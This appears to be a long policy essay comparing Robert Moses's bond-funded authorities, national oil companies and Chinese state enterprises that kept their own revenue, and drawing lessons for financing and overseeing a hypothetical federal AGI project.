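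This freedom had a good side. The Bronx-Whitestone Bridge opened in 1939, three months early and under budget. Jackson also defends Moses against the charge of corruption, noting that he left an estate of only $50,000. Mayors had some control over Moses, because they appointed Triborough's board members and could decline to reappoint them, so Partisan Review went a little too far when it described his empire as "completely free from public accountability, except to the bondholders". In practice, though, mayors kept reappointing him because he got things built and had powerful friends.

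### How Moses lost

In 1939 Moses wanted to build a bridge from Brooklyn to the southern tip of Manhattan, where others wanted a tunnel. He had the city's approval, but he also needed permission from the War Department, which refused it. The official reason was that an enemy could bomb the bridge and trap ships in the Brooklyn Navy Yard. Two other bridges already stood between the yard and the sea, so the long feud between Moses and President Franklin Roosevelt probably mattered more. New York's promises to bondholders didn't help Moses, because they didn't bind the federal government.

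The state itself took much longer to stop him. By the 1960s, Governor Nelson Rockefeller wanted Triborough's surplus for New York's struggling subways and commuter railways. In 1968 he put Triborough under a new Metropolitan Transportation Authority and removed Moses from power. The bond contracts seemed to forbid this, and the bondholders' trustee, the bank responsible for enforcing their rights, could have fought it in court. The trustee was Chase Manhattan, whose president was the governor's brother David, and the bank settled.

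Partisan Review attributes the governor's success to his brother's support and to his own willingness to keep building, which made Moses unnecessary to his backers. Although the family connection was unusual, lenders would often have reason to settle in such cases. Moses had relied on the bondholders' rights to protect his empire, but the bondholders wanted interest payments, which they could get with somebody else running the bridges.

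Because of the settlement, no court decided whether the merger broke the state's promises. Nine years later the US Supreme Court ruled on a similar question about the Port Authority.

### Why two states could not take back a promise

The Port Authority made good money from cars and wanted to avoid commuter trains, which lost money. In 1958 a New Jersey bill would have made the authority take over rail services between New Jersey and New York. The authority fought the bill and also added a promise to its contracts with lenders that it would not issue bonds backed by its main reserve fund for a new facility unless it first certified that the bonds wouldn't seriously harm its credit. The bill failed, but the authority had found that promises to lenders could make a law more expensive while legislators were still debating it.

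Four years later the two states agreed that the Port Authority would take over one bankrupt railway, the Hudson & Manhattan, and build the World Trade Center. To reassure lenders, the states promised not to use the authority's pledged income for other loss-making passenger railways if the expected losses came to more than 1% of its total debt. By 1973 the limit was about $17 million a year, but the Hudson & Manhattan alone, where the fare had stayed at 30 cents since 1962, was losing $24.9 million. The authority therefore couldn't issue bonds for another line that lost money.

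During the oil crisis of 1974, the states wanted to raise bridge tolls and spend the money on trains, so they repealed the promise, even for people who already held bonds. A bank acting for the bondholders sued and lost in New Jersey's courts, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in its favor, four to three, in *United States Trust Company of New York v. New Jersey* (1977). The Court relied on the Constitution's Contract Clause, which forbids any state to pass a "Law impairing the Obligation of Contracts".

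The Court first considered whether the states had the power to make such a promise. A state can't sign away its duty to protect the public. If it promised lenders to keep a toll road open, for example, it could still close the road for health or safety reasons. But the 1962 promise was only about money, and a state that borrows must be able to make binding promises about money.

The states could still break the promise if this was reasonable and necessary for an important public purpose. Courts usually trust a legislature's judgment on such questions, but the Court was less deferential here because the states were excusing themselves from their own debts. Justice Blackmun wrote, "A governmental entity can always find a use for extra money." Repeal wasn't necessary, because the states could have taxed petrol or parking to pay for the trains, or changed the limit without abolishing it. It wasn't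 reasonable either, because it was already well known in 1962 that commuter railways lose money, which was why lenders had asked for the promise.

Justice Brennan and two others dissented. They thought the harm to bondholders was too small to justify such close scrutiny. They had a point, since the bonds had kept their "A" rating and their price had recovered after an initial fall.

The decision left the states some options. They could compensate the bondholders for the lost rights, or ask them to agree to a change, which required 60% consent. They could also sell new bonds without the promise, as they had started doing in 1973. But more than $1 billion of older bonds was still outstanding, and nobody expected the authority to repay it soon. A legislature that waits for such a promise to expire may have to wait until the last bond is repaid.

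### A governor's veto over tolls

New Jersey also had trouble with a law that took no money from lenders. The state had created a highway authority in 1952 to build the Garden State Parkway, and had promised the authority's bondholders that no other state agency would regulate the tolls. In 1973 the legislature barred the authority from changing its tolls or issuing bonds without written approval from the governor and one of two finance officials. The governor could also veto any other board action, except union agreements, by returning the minutes of the meeting within ten days.

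The bondholders' trustees sued. Their contract required the authority's earnings, after running costs, to be at least 1.2 times its yearly debt service. If it fell short, it had to hire traffic consultants and adopt the tolls they recommended. The newest bonds barred it from cutting any toll unless it would still earn 1.3 times its highest future debt service. They also let holders of 10% of the bonds make the trustee go to court.

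In *Fidelity Union Trust Co. v. NJ Highway Auth* (1978), a trial judge in the Superior Court of New Jersey ruled that the governor's control over tolls broke the contract with lenders. They had bargained for a quick, exact way to raise tolls, and now they might have to sue a governor first. The judge let the governor keep the veto over minutes, as long as it didn't interfere with the covenants.

The state appealed, and in *Fidelity Union Trust Co. v. NJ Highway Auth* (1981) all seven judges of the Supreme Court of New Jersey sided with it. The governor now shared the decision on tolls but had to follow the same 1.2 rule as the board, so the lenders' money was as safe as before. Nobody had promised the lenders that the same people would always run the parkway. The court also had "serious doubts" that a state could ever bargain away its right to reorganise its government.

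New York's highest court had reached the opposite result in 1977, after the legislature cancelled a toll increase on a Long Island parkway and required four stages of review for future increases. New Jersey's judges distinguished that case because the New York reviewers did not have to keep the promises made to bondholders. So a legislature can probably give an elected official control over an authority, as long as that official has to keep paying the lenders.

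This would leave a governor free to decide how the authority spends whatever it doesn't owe to lenders, but it would not allow even a small gift at the lenders' expense. In 1970 a New Jersey court struck down free travel on the parkway for members of the National Guard and Army Reserve on their way to training. The free travel would have cost the authority about $27,000 a year.

### What Congress owes when it breaks a contract

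The Contract Clause would protect lenders to an AI authority owned by New York or Texas, but it doesn't apply to Congress. If Congress repealed a promise to a federal AGI project's lenders, those lenders would have to rely on other parts of the Constitution and on ordinary contract law.

The promises in bonds still give bondholders some protection. In its 1977 opinion, the U.S. Supreme Court pointed to two earlier cases about the federal government's own promises. In *Lynch v. United States* (1934), it held that Congress couldn't cancel insurance policies it had sold to soldiers just because it needed the money. In *Perry v. United States* (1935), the owner of a $10,000 government bond complained that Congress had cancelled its promise to repay him in gold. The Court agreed that Congress had no power to do this, but awarded him nothing extra because he couldn't show that he had lost any purchasing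 power.

*United States v. Winstar* (1996) involved much larger sums. In the 1980s, regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising them generous accounting rules. Congress abolished those rules in 1989, and some of the banks collapsed. The Supreme Court held that Congress was free to change the law, but that the government had agreed to bear the cost if it did, and so owed damages for breach of contract. The Court did not restore the old rules.

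A federal covenant is therefore a weaker barrier than New York's promises to Triborough. If a state law breaks a bond contract, a court can strike it down, as one did in 1977, and the authority can continue as before. But Congress can usually change a federal project if it is willing to pay damages, and the Judgment Fund, which covers many court awards, might pay them without a new vote.

The sovereign acts doctrine gives the government a further defence when it passes a general law for the public good that happens to interfere with one of its contracts. If Congress required every AI developer to test its models for six months before release, the state project's lenders would probably get no damages for the lost sales. They would have a better case against a law that applied only to the state project.

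That distinction would be much less useful if the project had a monopoly, because any law on selling advanced AI would then apply to only one seller. A court would have to decide whether Congress was protecting the public or trying to get out of a bargain.

The government can owe money even when it acts to protect the public. In 1981, two oil companies paid the federal government $156 million for the right to look for oil off North Carolina. Congress later passed a law to protect the coast, which delayed their plans. In *Mobil Oil Exploration & Producing Southeast v. United States* (2000), the Supreme Court ordered the government to return the money, even though North Carolina had objected to the drilling and the companies might never have got permission.

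### What lenders to an AGI project might demand

Lenders would probably start with the kind of promise that protected the parkway's bondholders. A project repaying $30 billion over five years would owe about $6.8 billion a year. If it had to earn 1.2 times that amount after running costs, it would need about $8.2 billion. The extra $1.4 billion would protect lenders in a bad year, but in a good year it would be a surplus required by the contract, and Congress might have no say in how the project spent it.

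An AI project's customers might leave if it raised prices, so its lenders would also want promises about its products. They might ask the project to release new models on a schedule, keep selling existing ones, or never give away a model that competes with those it sells. The federal government might promise not to fund a second AI project, as New York promised not to build competing bridges.

Lenders might also limit unprofitable work. If they copied the Port Authority's limit of 1% of total debt, a project that owed $30 billion could lose only $300 million a year on such work. Depending on the wording, the limit might cover safety research, free access for universities, or withholding a model because it was too dangerous to sell.

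Suppose the project earns $12 billion a year after running costs, and Congress forbids it to sell its newest model, which cuts earnings by 40%, to $7.2 billion. The project can still pay its lenders the $6.8 billion it owes them that year, but it has broken its promise to earn $8.2 billion. The lenders could sue even though they had received every payment. As in *Perry*, they might struggle to prove much of a loss, unless the contract let them demand the whole $30 billion at once.

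Even a weak claim could affect the vote. Opponents of the restriction would tell Congress that it might cost taxpayers $30 billion, and nobody could be sure they were wrong until the courts ruled, perhaps years later. Lenders might not even need to sue, because a project that borrows every year to buy new chips depends on them, and they could charge more for the next loan or refuse to make it.

AI bonds would at least be short. A promise attached to a five-year bond would last only five years, while some toll-road bonds last forty. But Moses kept Triborough alive by selling new bonds before the old ones were paid off. If an AI project sold new five-year bonds every year with the same promises, the legislature would always be five years from being free of them.

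Congress could avoid most of these problems by acting before the first bond sale. The charter could forbid any promise about which models the project releases, require every bond contract to say that a safety restriction is not a breach, and let the government repay the bonds early at face value. Lenders would want more interest. An extra percentage point on $30 billion of debt would cost up to $300 million a year, much less than the project might have to pay to get out of a bad contract later. A president who wanted to protect the project from future Congresses would have good reason to leave those clauses out, and a project in a hurry to borrow would be unlikely to object.

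## National oil companies that kept their own revenue

National oil companies, the state-owned firms that produce or sell a country's oil, have often kept money that was supposed to go to the treasury, whereas Robert Moses and the power agencies kept their income because legislatures had agreed to it in advance. These companies are among the largest public bodies that fund themselves from their own sales. *Massive and Misunderstood* (Heller and Mihalyi, 2019) puts the assets of those that published figures for 2017 at $3.1 trillion.

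### How the money stays inside the company

In most countries the state owns the oil underground, and the law lets a national company sell some or all of it. Buyers pay the company, which subtracts its self-reported costs and sends the rest to the treasury as taxes, royalties or dividends. An ordinary US agency, by contrast, has to hand over every dollar it receives before deducting anything.

Suppose a company sells $10 billion of oil that cost $3 billion to produce, so it owes the treasury $7 billion. It might pay friendly contractors $1 billion more than their work is worth and report the whole bill as a cost. It might sell oil to its own refinery abroad for $500 million below the market price, which moves that profit to a country where its own government can't easily reach it. It might spend $1.5 billion subsidising petrol for voters or paying soldiers on the government's behalf, and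 deduct that too. It might use $1 billion of the oil to repay a loan it took out last year and has already spent. If it does all of this, the treasury gets $3 billion instead of $7 billion.

Some of this spending might be good for the country, since soldiers need pay and a loan secured on oil can build a road. But the legislature never voted on any of it, and may not find out until the company runs short of money. Economists call spending on the government's behalf "quasi-fiscal", and it is very common. *Reforming National Oil Companies* (Heller, Mahdavi and Schreuder, 2014) compared twelve companies and found that only Norway's avoided it altogether.

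### Pertamina paid for the army

In 1957 Indonesia's army put Ibnu Sutowo, an officer, in charge of a small state oil company. By 1968 he was running a much larger one, Pertamina. Foreign companies pumped most of Indonesia's oil, and they paid the government's share through Pertamina. The official budget covered only part of what the army cost, and Sutowo supplied much of the rest. President Suharto was a general who depended on the army, so he had little reason to interfere.

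Pertamina also went into tankers, hotels, steel, fertiliser and an airline. A commission that Suharto appointed complained in 1970 that nobody controlled the company. A 1971 law put a board of ministers over Sutowo, who mostly ignored it.

In 1972 Indonesia agreed with the International Monetary Fund to limit state companies' foreign loans of between one and fifteen years. Pertamina switched to loans of less than a year and spent the money on projects that would take many years to pay off. TVA similarly used leases to get around its debt ceiling, but Pertamina's method was far more dangerous because the company had to find new lenders every few months.

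Early in 1975 Pertamina missed a payment on a $40 million loan from a Dallas bank. The government then discovered that the company had debts and commitments of about $10.5 billion, roughly a third of Indonesia's annual economic output. Pertamina had also withheld several hundred million dollars in taxes that foreign companies had paid it to pass on to the government. The central bank took over the debts, officials negotiated some of the tanker contracts down, and Suharto dismissed Sutowo in 1976.

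This happened a year after the world oil price had roughly quadrupled. Pertamina's income was higher than ever, but it got into trouble because banks were happy to lend to a company with so much oil. An AGI project with fast-growing sales could probably borrow just as easily.

### Venezuela's managers moved profits abroad

Petróleos de Venezuela (PDVSA), which Venezuela created when it nationalised its oil industry in the mid-1970s, was much better run. Its managers were mostly professionals from the foreign companies it had replaced. They saved more than $5 billion abroad for future investment. In 1982 the government was short of dollars, so it had the central bank take control of the money. A devaluation a few months later destroyed much of its value.

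PDVSA's managers concluded that cash was not safe from politicians, so they started to buy refineries. The company bought into a German refining business in 1983, then bought half of the American refiner Citgo in 1986 and the rest in 1990. It signed long contracts to supply its refineries with crude oil, often at a discount, so that profits appeared in Germany or the United States instead of Venezuela. Some of these contracts also served as security for the refineries' lenders, which made them hard for a later government to cancel, and Moses had used bondholders in the same way.

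The oil economist Bernard Mommer calculated that PDVSA paid the state 71 cents of every dollar it took in during 1981 and only 39 cents in 2000. Mommer was not a neutral source, since he later became a deputy oil minister under President Hugo Chávez, whose government wanted to control the company. The share also fell because Venezuela cut oil taxes in the 1990s and ageing fields cost more to run. Defenders of the refineries add that Venezuela's heavy crude is difficult to process and needed a guaranteed buyer.

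Still, PDVSA's managers deliberately put money where the government couldn't take it, and many of them thought they were protecting the company from waste. They may have been right that politicians would waste the money, but the refineries also kept it from elected governments with good plans for it. Having its own revenue protected PDVSA from capture by politicians, at least until Chávez took control of it in 2003, but it also left the managers accountable to almost nobody.

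### Sonangol and the missing $32 billion

Angola was in civil war for most of the period from its independence in 1975 to 2002. Its national oil company, Sonangol, was well run when much of the state barely functioned, so the government gave it many other jobs. Sonangol paid for fuel subsidies and public works, and helped arrange loans that the country would repay in oil.

In a typical loan of this kind, a foreign bank pays a contractor to build a road in Angola. Sonangol ships oil to a buyer, who pays into an account abroad. The bank takes its repayment from that account, and only the remainder goes to Angola. Neither the payment to the contractor nor the repayment to the bank has to pass through the treasury.

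In 2011 the IMF compared the oil money that Angola's government should have received with what it had recorded spending or saving. About $32 billion was unaccounted for from 2007 to 2010, equal to a quarter of Angola's yearly output. Heller and colleagues report that later work traced a large part of it to spending on the state's behalf by Sonangol, the national oil company, and to money sent to accounts abroad to service loans.

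So most of the $32 billion was probably not stolen in any simple sense. But it took outside economists to notice that it was missing, and Angolan legislators could not have said what it was spent on. Heller and colleagues gave Sonangol their highest rating for achieving what its government wanted and a much weaker one for public accountability, a combination that might satisfy a president who wants results.

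### What Nigeria's company may keep in 2026

In February 2014 Lamido Sanusi, the governor of Nigeria's central bank, told a Senate committee that about $20 billion was missing. He said the Nigerian National Petroleum Corporation (NNPC) had sold some $67 billion of oil in nineteen months and passed on only $47 billion. NNPC replied that it had spent much of the difference on subsidised fuel and its own operations, and that some of the oil belonged to a subsidiary. President Goodluck Jonathan suspended Sanusi the same month.

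The government hired the accounting firm PwC, which concluded that NNPC should refund at least $1.48 billion. That was far less than $20 billion, but PwC could not get full accounts from the subsidiary. It also found that the law let NNPC pay its own costs, without limit, before remitting anything, and compared this to a blank cheque. Much of the argument was therefore about whether the company had been allowed to keep the money.

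The Petroleum Industry Act of 2021 turned Nigeria's national oil company, NNPC, into a commercial company. According to *Five Years of the Petroleum Industry Act* (Odinkalu, 2026), the company must operate profitably "without recourse to government funds". The president, who is also the petroleum minister, still appoints its board and management.

Many of Nigeria's oil fields operate under contracts that divide the oil left after costs, called profit oil, between the private operator and the state. Under the act, NNPC kept 30% of the state's share as a management fee and another 30% for exploring new areas. The remaining 40% went to the Federation Account, which the federal, state and local governments share. NNPC could also keep 20% of its own profits for working capital and investment.

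President Bola Tinubu ended both 30% deductions by executive order on February 13, 2026. According to State House's *President Tinubu Signs Executive Order for Direct Remittance* (2026), the private operators must now pay the government's share directly into the Federation Account rather than through NNPC. NNPC can still keep 20% of its profits. Tinubu has promised a wider review of the act.

The presidency said that the act's deductions diverted more than two-thirds of what the governments might have received. This seems about right for the profit-sharing contracts. NNPC had budgeted about 1.42 trillion naira for the two deductions in 2025, or about 950 billion for eight months, according to BusinessDay's *Federation account to earn above N1.4 trillion*. Energy in Africa, citing the World Bank, reports that the company paid over 424 billion naira from these contracts between January and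 August of that year. If NNPC stuck to its budget, it kept 69% of the money from these contracts. But the contracts are a small part of its business. NNPC's chief executive claimed that it paid 19.5 trillion naira to the Federation Account between April 2025 and June 2026, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026).

The order has shifted cash from NNPCL to the government. Olaoluwa reports in *NNPCL battles liquidity pressure under Tinubu’s direct revenue remittance order* that the three levels of government have received record income, while the company is so short of money that it has stopped sending staff abroad for training.

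The legislature's position is less clear. Nairametrics' *FG defends Executive Order 9, says it enforces revenue remittance* (2026) reports the government's defence that the constitution requires revenue to enter official accounts before anyone can appropriate or spend it. That defence describes well why legislatures want to control receipts. Yet Trust Radio's *When the president makes the law* objects that Tinubu rewrote an act of the National Assembly without the assembly passing any change. A president who can use a decree to remove a company's right to keep money can probably use one to restore it.

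In November 2026, at a three-day retreat on subjects including legislative oversight, the speaker of the House of Representatives called for evidence that the 2021 act had benefited Nigerians. NNPC, the company under oversight, had organised the retreat with the speaker's office, according to ChapiOdekina (2026), in *PIA*.

### How Norway split Statoil's income

Norway's parliament founded Statoil in 1972 and soon gave it at least half of every new oil licence. By the early 1980s, forecasts showed that a few large fields would give the company an enormous income for such a small country. Kåre Willoch's Conservative government feared that Statoil would become too powerful for politicians to control. The Labour Party, which had built the company up, was reluctant to weaken it.

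In 1984 the parties agreed to divide most of Statoil's stakes in oil fields in two, starting on January 1, 1985. Statoil kept one part, and the state took the other directly, in an arrangement called the State's Direct Financial Interest. The state now paid its share of the investment through the budget and received its share of the income.

At the Gullfaks field, for example, the split cut Statoil's share from 85% to 12% and gave the other 73% to the state. If the field made $1 billion, Statoil would have collected $850 million before the split and paid tax on it. After the split, it would have collected $120 million, and $730 million would have gone to the state without entering Statoil's accounts. Norway later began paying its oil income into a national savings fund.

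Parliament acted before Gullfaks began producing oil at the end of 1986, so Statoil lost money it was expecting but had not started to spend. When outsiders tried to control Pertamina and Sonangol, an army or a government already relied on the companies' payments. Statoil had no such clients, and its managers had less to offer anyone who might have defended them.

Norwegian officials also knew roughly what the oil was worth. A separate directorate collected technical data, and private companies that owned shares of the same fields had a strong incentive to object if Statoil inflated the costs. Statoil had to send its plans to parliament through the ministry. Because Norway already had a working tax system, the government could challenge Statoil and still pay salaries the next month.

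Political conditions also favoured the reform. Statoil kept its staff, continued to run fields and sold the state's oil as well as its own, which made the reform easier for Labour to accept. Labour kept the reform when it returned to power in 1986. Norway also has no president who could have vetoed it, whereas a US president could veto a similar split for an AGI project.

Statoil could still waste money. In 1987 it emerged that a refinery project at Mongstad was about 6 billion kroner over budget. The chief executive and the board lost their jobs, whereas most people at Pertamina did not.

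Other countries can copy Norway's rules more easily than its circumstances. Nigeria's 2021 act also separated the oil company from its regulators, but the president appoints the company's managers and runs the ministry above them.

### How much national oil companies pass on

The Natural Resource Governance Institute (NRGI), a research group, has tried to measure how much oil money stays inside state companies. Its database covers 71 companies in 61 countries. NRGI takes the figures from public reports, applies the same definitions throughout, and adds data on each country's government revenue.

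The median national oil company passed 23% of its gross revenue to its government in 2013 and 17% in 2015, after the oil price had collapsed, according to Heller and Mihalyi. *Risky Bet* (Manley and Heller, 2021) puts the 2018 median at 22% and reports that 20 of the 36 companies with usable data passed on less than a quarter that year. NRGI's *National Oil Company Database Data Update Summary* (2025) describes the newest edition of the database, which extends the data to 2024 but has figures for only eight companies in that year and gives no new median.

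A low percentage doesn't prove that a company is hoarding money, because gross revenue also has to cover wages, drilling and purchases of other producers' oil. Thailand's PTT passes on less than 5%, partly because it is a large refiner and trader with high costs, while Chad's company passes on more than 90%. The median also leaves out companies that publish too little, and those might well be the ones with the most to hide. *Hidden Giants* (Manley, Mihalyi and Heller, 2019) reports that in 2013, companies that produced 57% of all national oil companies' output published no independently audited accounts.

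Between 2011 and 2014, when oil was expensive, the companies' payments to governments stayed roughly flat while their own spending rose. When prices fell, the payments dropped faster than revenue, so governments bore much of the loss. This pattern is what one would expect of managers who decide for themselves how much they need. However, some of the spending may have paid off later, and private oil companies also spent heavily in those years.

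In at least 25 countries, the national oil company collects money equal to more than 20% of all government revenue, the threshold at which Heller and Mihalyi call a country dependent on its oil company. In Nigeria the figure ranged from 45% to 74%. A government this dependent can't easily punish the company, since anything that disrupts the company's sales also disrupts the budget.

National oil companies that sell shares seem more likely to pay dividends. In 2013, twelve of the thirteen companies listed on a stock exchange paid one, compared with fewer than a third of the others. But a listing doesn't guarantee honesty. Brazil's Petrobras was listed in New York and had a good rating for public accountability when investigators exposed a bribery scheme at the company in 2014. *Doubling down* (Heller, 2017) reports that corrupt officials had taken more than $2 billion and that the company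 wrote off $17 billion.

### How much a company should keep

As a rule of thumb, Heller and colleagues suggest that a national oil company has a stronger case for keeping its revenue when it needs to invest more, and a weaker case when it provides a larger share of all public revenue.

| | Small share of public revenue | Large share of public revenue |
|---|---|---|
| **Large investment needs** | Keep a lot and pay tax like a private firm (Norway) | Keep a lot, with stronger checks (Malaysia) |
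| **Small investment needs** | Keep little (Ghana before it produced oil) | Keep least of all (Congo-Brazzaville) |

Keeping too little revenue also harms these companies. Iran's national oil company depended on unreliable budget transfers, which made it hard to maintain old fields. Malaysia's Petronas has paid the state as much as 74% of its net income and complained that this was hurting production. Heller and colleagues also cite research finding that companies do better when politicians review results afterwards, with real consequences for managers, than when many officials have to approve each decision beforehand.

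An AGI project today would be in the same category as Norway. It needs a great deal of investment, and even with all of Anthropic's and OpenAI's customers, it would earn about $108 billion a year, roughly 2% of what the US government collects. Under the rule, it would need stronger checks once it reached 20%, or more than $1 trillion a year, but by then it would be much harder to check. Norway avoided this problem by changing the split while most of the money was still only forecast. Congress could write a formula into the charter that lowers the share the project keeps as its revenue grows.

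However, the rule covers only money. An oil company can endanger the budget long before it endangers anything else, but that may not be true of a company that builds AGI.

### Why AI revenue is different from oil revenue

A state that owns an oil field has an asset that competitors can't copy. Saudi Arabia can pump a barrel for a few dollars and sell it for many times that, for decades. Manley and Heller estimate that new oil projects in countries with national companies will run for an average of 31 years. A leading AI model loses its lead within months. Without a monopoly, an AGI project would therefore have much less profit to divert than Sonangol had, and if a ruler took too much of it, the project's model would soon be outdated.

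High costs can also hide waste. An oil company that keeps most of its revenue has to explain what it is drilling, but an AGI project could truthfully say it needed nearly everything it earned for chips and research. Few outsiders could tell a necessary $10 billion training run from a wasteful one. Norway had private partners in each field to check the bills. An AGI project might have no one to do this unless its charter required outside investors or auditors with full access to its computing records.

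Sales of model access are also harder to check from outside than sales of oil. An auditor can count tankers and look up the price of crude that day. Model access involves no shipments to count, private access to a new model has no public market price, and large customers often negotiate discounts. Suppose the project licenses its model to a foreign subsidiary for $1 billion a year, and the subsidiary sells access for $5 billion and spends $1 billion on serving customers. The other $3 billion is abroad, as PDVSA's refinery profits were.

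An auditor with access to the project's own systems would have better records than an oil inspector, because computers can record every request, who made it and what they paid. Missing records would themselves look suspicious, whereas an oil company can blame missing barrels on thieves or faulty meters. Congress would need to require that access in the original law.

Borrowing against future sales would be harder for an AGI project than it was for Angola. A bank that lends against oil knows the oil will still be there in ten years and that somebody will buy it, but it can't know what access to today's models will be worth next year. A friendly government or a large company might still pay $10 billion in advance for several years of access to whatever the project builds. The project would receive the money at once, and a later Congress that wanted to use the computing power would find that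 the project had already sold it.

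## Who keeps the profits of China's state-owned enterprises

From 1994 to 2007, the biggest companies owned by China's central government paid taxes but gave the government none of their after-tax profit. The government had stopped asking for this money, so they didn't have to hide it, as some national oil companies elsewhere did. Their managers could spend huge sums without a vote in the National People's Congress, China's legislature. But the Communist Party chose the most important managers and could promote them, move them or have them jailed.

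### Why the government stopped collecting profits

Under central planning, state enterprises handed over all their profits to the government, which paid for their investments and covered their losses. These profits made up more than half of government revenue in 1978, according to the World Bank's *SOE Dividends* (2005). Managers had little reason to try to make a profit, because a factory that made money ended up no better off than one that lost it. In the 1980s the government let enterprises keep some of their profits and pay bonuses out of them. Officials then had to bargain with each enterprise over its share, and government revenue fell.

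The 1994 tax reform ended the bargaining by taxing every enterprise at the same rate and letting it keep the rest. As the owner, the state still had a right to the after-tax profits, but it decided not to collect them for the time being. The economist Naughton, in *SASAC and Rising Corporate Power in China*, calls this "a rather casual decision". Reformers wanted managers to be more independent, and a demand for dividends might have restarted the bargaining. There was also little to collect, since industrial state enterprises' profits came to only 1.8% of China's economic output in 1994 and many of the firms needed new capital.

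The arrangement lasted thirteen years, during which the companies became rich. The central government's firms earned about 300 billion yuan in 2003 and almost 1 trillion in 2007, when their earnings equaled about 4% of the country's output. Many had sold shares in their subsidiaries on stock exchanges, and some of the large subsidiaries paid out 20% to 60% of their earnings as dividends. Private investors received dividends on even small holdings, but the state's part went to the parent companies, which kept it, so none of it reached the government budget.

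### The arguments over retained profits

The case for letting the companies keep their profits was strongest in the early 1990s, when most of them performed poorly and the government wanted them to reinvest and grow faster (Xin 2007, *Capital budget for State-owned enterprises sought in 2007*). They also had to close old factories, lay off workers and stop running schools and hospitals. But the World Bank pointed out that the state had taken over most of these costs, which was one reason profits had risen so much. By 2005, the restructuring costs were therefore a better reason for the companies to repay the state than to keep all their profits.

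The World Bank accepted that a well-run company with good projects should reinvest its profits. Microsoft, for example, paid no dividends while it was growing fast, and started only after it had saved $49 billion and its growth had slowed. The World Bank objected that nobody outside China's state-owned companies checked whether their projects were any good. Managers with plenty of cash don't have to convince a lender that a project is sound, and they may invest simply because they want to run something bigger. Retained earnings across all Chinese companies, including private ones, were about 20% of economic output, double the share in the United States or France, and paid for more than half of all company investment.

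Retained profits also weakened the government's control over the economy. China Daily (2006) observed that if the government thought China had too many steel plants and told banks not to finance another, a state company could still build one with its own money. Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, thought the chairman of a state company was unlikely to give cash back, particularly when banks had been told to lend less.

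The public got little from the companies it nominally owned. The World Bank calculated that 4.8% of state enterprises' profits in 2002 would have covered all 27 billion yuan in fees that China's primary and junior secondary schools charged. It wanted dividends to go through the ordinary budget, so that spending on new factories would be weighed against spending on schools and hospitals, and nobody could spend the money without the legislature's approval.

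One Scandinavian official told the World Bank that a wholly state-owned company should pay out all its profit unless it could propose investments with a reasonable return for the risk. This rule makes sense for a power company, but it would do little to restrain an AGI project, which could always propose another training run as an investment.

### The first payments

In 2003 China created the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) to act as owner of the central government's non-financial companies. SASAC wanted to collect their dividends itself and use them to reorganise the companies. The finance ministry insisted that only it could collect public money, and won after years of argument. The State Council, China's cabinet, decided in May 2007 to start a trial budget for the earnings, according to Xinhua's *Separate budget on SOE earnings to present* (2007). This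 state capital budget is separate from the general budget, which pays for schools, the army and most other public services.

Some had proposed that the companies pay the government 20% of their after-tax profits, but the State Council settled on much less. Naughton suspects intense lobbying by the companies, which argued they needed the money to compete internationally. The first payment was only about 17 billion yuan, or 2% of their profits, partly because the government charged half the normal amount that year.

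| Central state companies | 2007 | 2014 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 10% | 25% | 35% |
| Oil, power, telecoms and coal | 10% | 20% | 35% |
| Competitive industries, such as steel and construction | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| Military industry and research institutes | 0% for three years | 10% | 20% |

Even these low rates cost the companies less than they seemed to, because China cut its corporate tax rate from 33% to 25% in January 2008. An oil company that made 100 yuan before tax would have paid 33 yuan in tax under the old rules. Under the new rules, it would have paid 25 yuan in tax and 10% of the remaining 75 yuan as a dividend, for a total of 32.5 yuan. A steel company in the 5% group would have paid 28.75 yuan. Many companies had already paid less than the full tax rate, so they saved less from the cut, but Naughton concludes that they ended up with about as much money as before.

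In this example, the general budget loses 8 yuan of tax and the new state capital budget gains 7.5. The rules for the new budget, *中央国有资本经营预算编报办法*, reserved its money mainly for developing and restructuring state companies and for national strategy and security. China made the companies pay dividends, but the public was no better off unless the money later moved to the general budget.

### The 30% goal and the increase in 2025

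In November 2013 the party's Central Committee set a goal of raising the share of state capital returns paid into public finances to 30% by 2020. This could mean that companies should hand over 30% of their profits, or that 30% of what they handed over should go to the general budget. On the first reading, the central government missed the deadline by several years, since the highest rate in its 2014 system was 25%.

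Some state companies were also paying nothing. *为何需要关注“国有资本经营预算”新规？* (2024), a note by the broker 中国银河证券, mentions more than 1,000 firms that belonged to ministries and had never entered the state capital budget. In January 2024 the State Council published plans to include them and improve how the government collected the money.

The large increase came in 2025, when the government was short of money because tax receipts were barely growing and income from land sales was falling. Wang (2026), in *SOEs to share more after-tax profits with govt*, reports that central companies handed over 375 billion yuan of profits that year, nearly 79% more than in 2024. Payments rose by 81% from oil and petrochemical companies and by 78% from telecoms companies. Raising the rate from 20% to 35% would by itself increase payments by 75%, so the new rate accounts for nearly all of the growth.

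The legislature had little to do with the decision. In March 2025 it approved a budget that projected central state capital revenue of about 225 billion yuan. The State Council raised the rates at which state-owned enterprises remit profits later that year, and revenue reached 390 billion, according to the Ministry of Finance's *Report on the Execution of the Central and Local Budgets for 2025* (2026). Delegates received that report on March 5, 2026, after the money had come in. *Beijing secretly raised SOE remittance in 2025* (2026), by the consultancy Trivium China, describes the increase as quiet. In the United States, a change this large in how much a public corporation may keep would normally need an act of Congress.

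The finance ministry expects central revenue to fall by 4.8% in 2026, to about 372 billion yuan, because some companies made less profit in 2025. Caixin's *China’s State Capital Budget Revenue Jumps 40% as SOE Remittances Rise* (2026) reports that the central government collected 122 billion yuan in the first seven months, 84.8% more than a year earlier. The two figures probably differ so much because the higher rates took effect partway through 2025, so the seven-month comparison includes 2025 months under the old rates.

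Provinces set their own rates for the companies they own, and are also raising those rates. Guangxi, for example, has charged financial and resource companies 35% and others 30% since 2025 (Wang 2026, *SOEs return more profits to State*). Local governments' state capital revenue grew from about 95 billion yuan in 2015 to 464 billion in 2025.

These sums are still small compared with what state companies pay in tax. The companies made 4.04 trillion yuan of profit in 2025 and paid 5.88 trillion in taxes and fees, according to Xinhua's *China's SOEs register 0.5 pct revenue growth in 2025* (2026). State capital revenue that year was 855 billion yuan, including money from selling state assets. The government therefore never depended on dividends as much as Angola did on payments from its oil company, and could let state companies keep their profits for a long time.

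### How much comes back to state companies

In the early years, Naughton expected most of the dividends to return to SASAC, which planned to use the money to buy some companies, restructure others, and pay for laid-off workers. The companies were in effect pooling money for state industry, but this still moved some power from managers to officials, because a tobacco company that handed over 1 billion yuan couldn't choose which steel company got it.

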